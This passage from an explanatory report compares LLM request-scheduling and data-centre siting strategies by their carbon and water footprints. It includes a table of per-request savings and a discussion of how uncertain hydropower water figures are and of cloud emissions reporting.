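Data centres use water for cooling, and generating their electricity also uses water. The cleanest electricity doesn't always use the least water. Moore, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Carbon-Aware and Water-Efficient LLM Scheduling in Geo-Distributed Cloud Datacenters*, assume that wind power uses 0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour and hydropower 67 litres. Moving a request from wind to hydropower barely changes its carbon footprint, but by these values, generating the electricity uses over 300 times as much water.

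The scheduling system SLIT can minimise carbon, water, cost or the wait for the first token, or balance all four. In a simulated day of requests to two Llama models in 12 data centres across North America, Europe, East Asia and Oceania, the carbon version cut emissions by 98–99% compared with two existing schedulers, and the water version cut water use by 97–99%. Each gave up some performance on the other measures. The balanced version beat one scheduler on all four measures and the other on all but the wait, which was similar.

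Cleaner grids alone can hardly explain savings this large. SLIT's cost version cut energy costs by 96–99%, and electricity prices don't usually differ between regions by a factor close to 100. SLIT's schedules must therefore use much less electricity, perhaps because more machines are idle or off. Topcu and colleagues also point out that SLIT makes a fixed plan every 15 minutes and doesn't model queues or how batching affects response times.

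*A Time-Resolved, SLO-Aware and Bi-Objective Framework* (2025) reports smaller savings and gives enough detail to separate the effect of routing from that of efficiency. In a simulated day of 500 million requests, the framework chooses the region, batch size and hardware every five minutes, and it can also ask the model for shorter answers. The first three rows of the table give the results for GPT-4o, and the last two are carbon and water divided by energy.

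| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per request (Wh) | 0.688 | 0.290 | −58% |
| Emissions per request (g CO2) | 0.243 | 0.051 | −79% |
| Water per request (mL) | 2.39 | 0.98 | −59% |
| Emissions per kWh (g CO2) | 353 | 175 | −50% |
| Water per kWh (litres) | 3.48 | 3.38 | −3% |

Moving requests to cleaner grids halved emissions per kilowatt-hour but barely changed water use per kilowatt-hour. Nearly all of the water saving came from using less electricity, through measures such as larger batches and shorter answers. Those measures also accounted for slightly more than half of the carbon saving, measured on a logarithmic scale.

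When only the region can change in the simulation, a site with hydropower has the lowest carbon emissions and a site with nuclear power uses the least water. The best combinations split requests between the two sites, and among these, lowering one footprint always raises the other.

The size of the conflict is very uncertain because it depends on the value used for hydropower's water consumption. This simulation uses 5.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, chosen to make the conflict clear, while Moore and colleagues use a value 12 times as high. For a prompt that needs 0.24 Wh, the two values give 1.3 and 16 millilitres. Much of the water evaporates from reservoirs, so the amount varies between dams. It also depends on how an analyst divides the loss between electricity and other uses such as irrigation.

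Attenni and colleagues found a less extreme pattern for short cloud programs. Choosing where and when to run them solely to lower carbon emissions reduced emissions by up to 85%, and choosing solely to lower water use reduced it by about 50%. A company in a dry region may reasonably prefer to save water, because a litre matters more where water is scarce, whereas a gram of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted.

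### Choosing where to build

A company that builds its data centre on a cleaner grid doesn't need spare accelerators in several regions and can keep conversations' caches. *The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* (2026) reports that the choice of US region can cut the carbon emissions of AI data centres by up to 49% or raise them by up to 90%. If both percentages use the same baseline, emissions in the worst region are 3.7 times those in the best. The paper concludes that location affects environmental outcomes about as strongly as hardware efficiency does.

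In Bernhard and Yardimci's replay, the fixed allocation accounted for more of the savings than the hourly choices did. This gives a rough idea of what siting could save without constant rerouting, though they assumed equal capacity everywhere and didn't model construction or long-run changes to the grid.

Unlike choosing a cleaner site for a new data center, routing can start immediately and adapt when grids change. The two approaches also work together, since routing can do little if all of a company's sites are on similar grids. For an expanding company, the location of the next data center probably matters more than better routing software, as long as the clean grid has spare capacity and users' data may legally go there.

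### What customers can choose and see

A company that uses an open-weight model can make a similar choice without building anything. It can rent accelerators in any cloud region that has them, or pay a provider on a clean grid, such as Berget AI in Sweden, to run the model. With a closed model, the company can choose only among the regions its provider offers, and may not know where a particular request runs.

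Choosing one region for a whole service avoids most of the problems of hourly routing. The carbon saving is less certain if the region is already full, because the new customer may push another customer's work onto a dirtier grid. If many customers keep asking for capacity there, the provider has a reason to build more.

Google Cloud gives customers a monthly report of their emissions, divided by product, project and region. Customers can't see the hourly figures behind the monthly totals, so they can't check whether moving requests at a particular hour helped. Those in a private preview can also see their energy use. Google says no outside party has verified or assured the customer figures, although one has reviewed the method.

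Google's report is more useful for comparing regions than for comparing how efficient products are. Within one internal service at one location, Google divides emissions among products in proportion to their list prices. If a customer switches between two such products with the same price, the reported emissions per unit stay the same, even if one product uses half as much electricity. Moving the same product to a cleaner region does lower the location-based figure.

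In *GreenPASS*, Pan, Bian and Shahrad (2026) propose a system in which the cloud provider helps customers move work between regions. Because the provider knows how much spare capacity each site has, it could spread the moves out and avoid the crowding that Hanafy and colleagues found when customers act separately.
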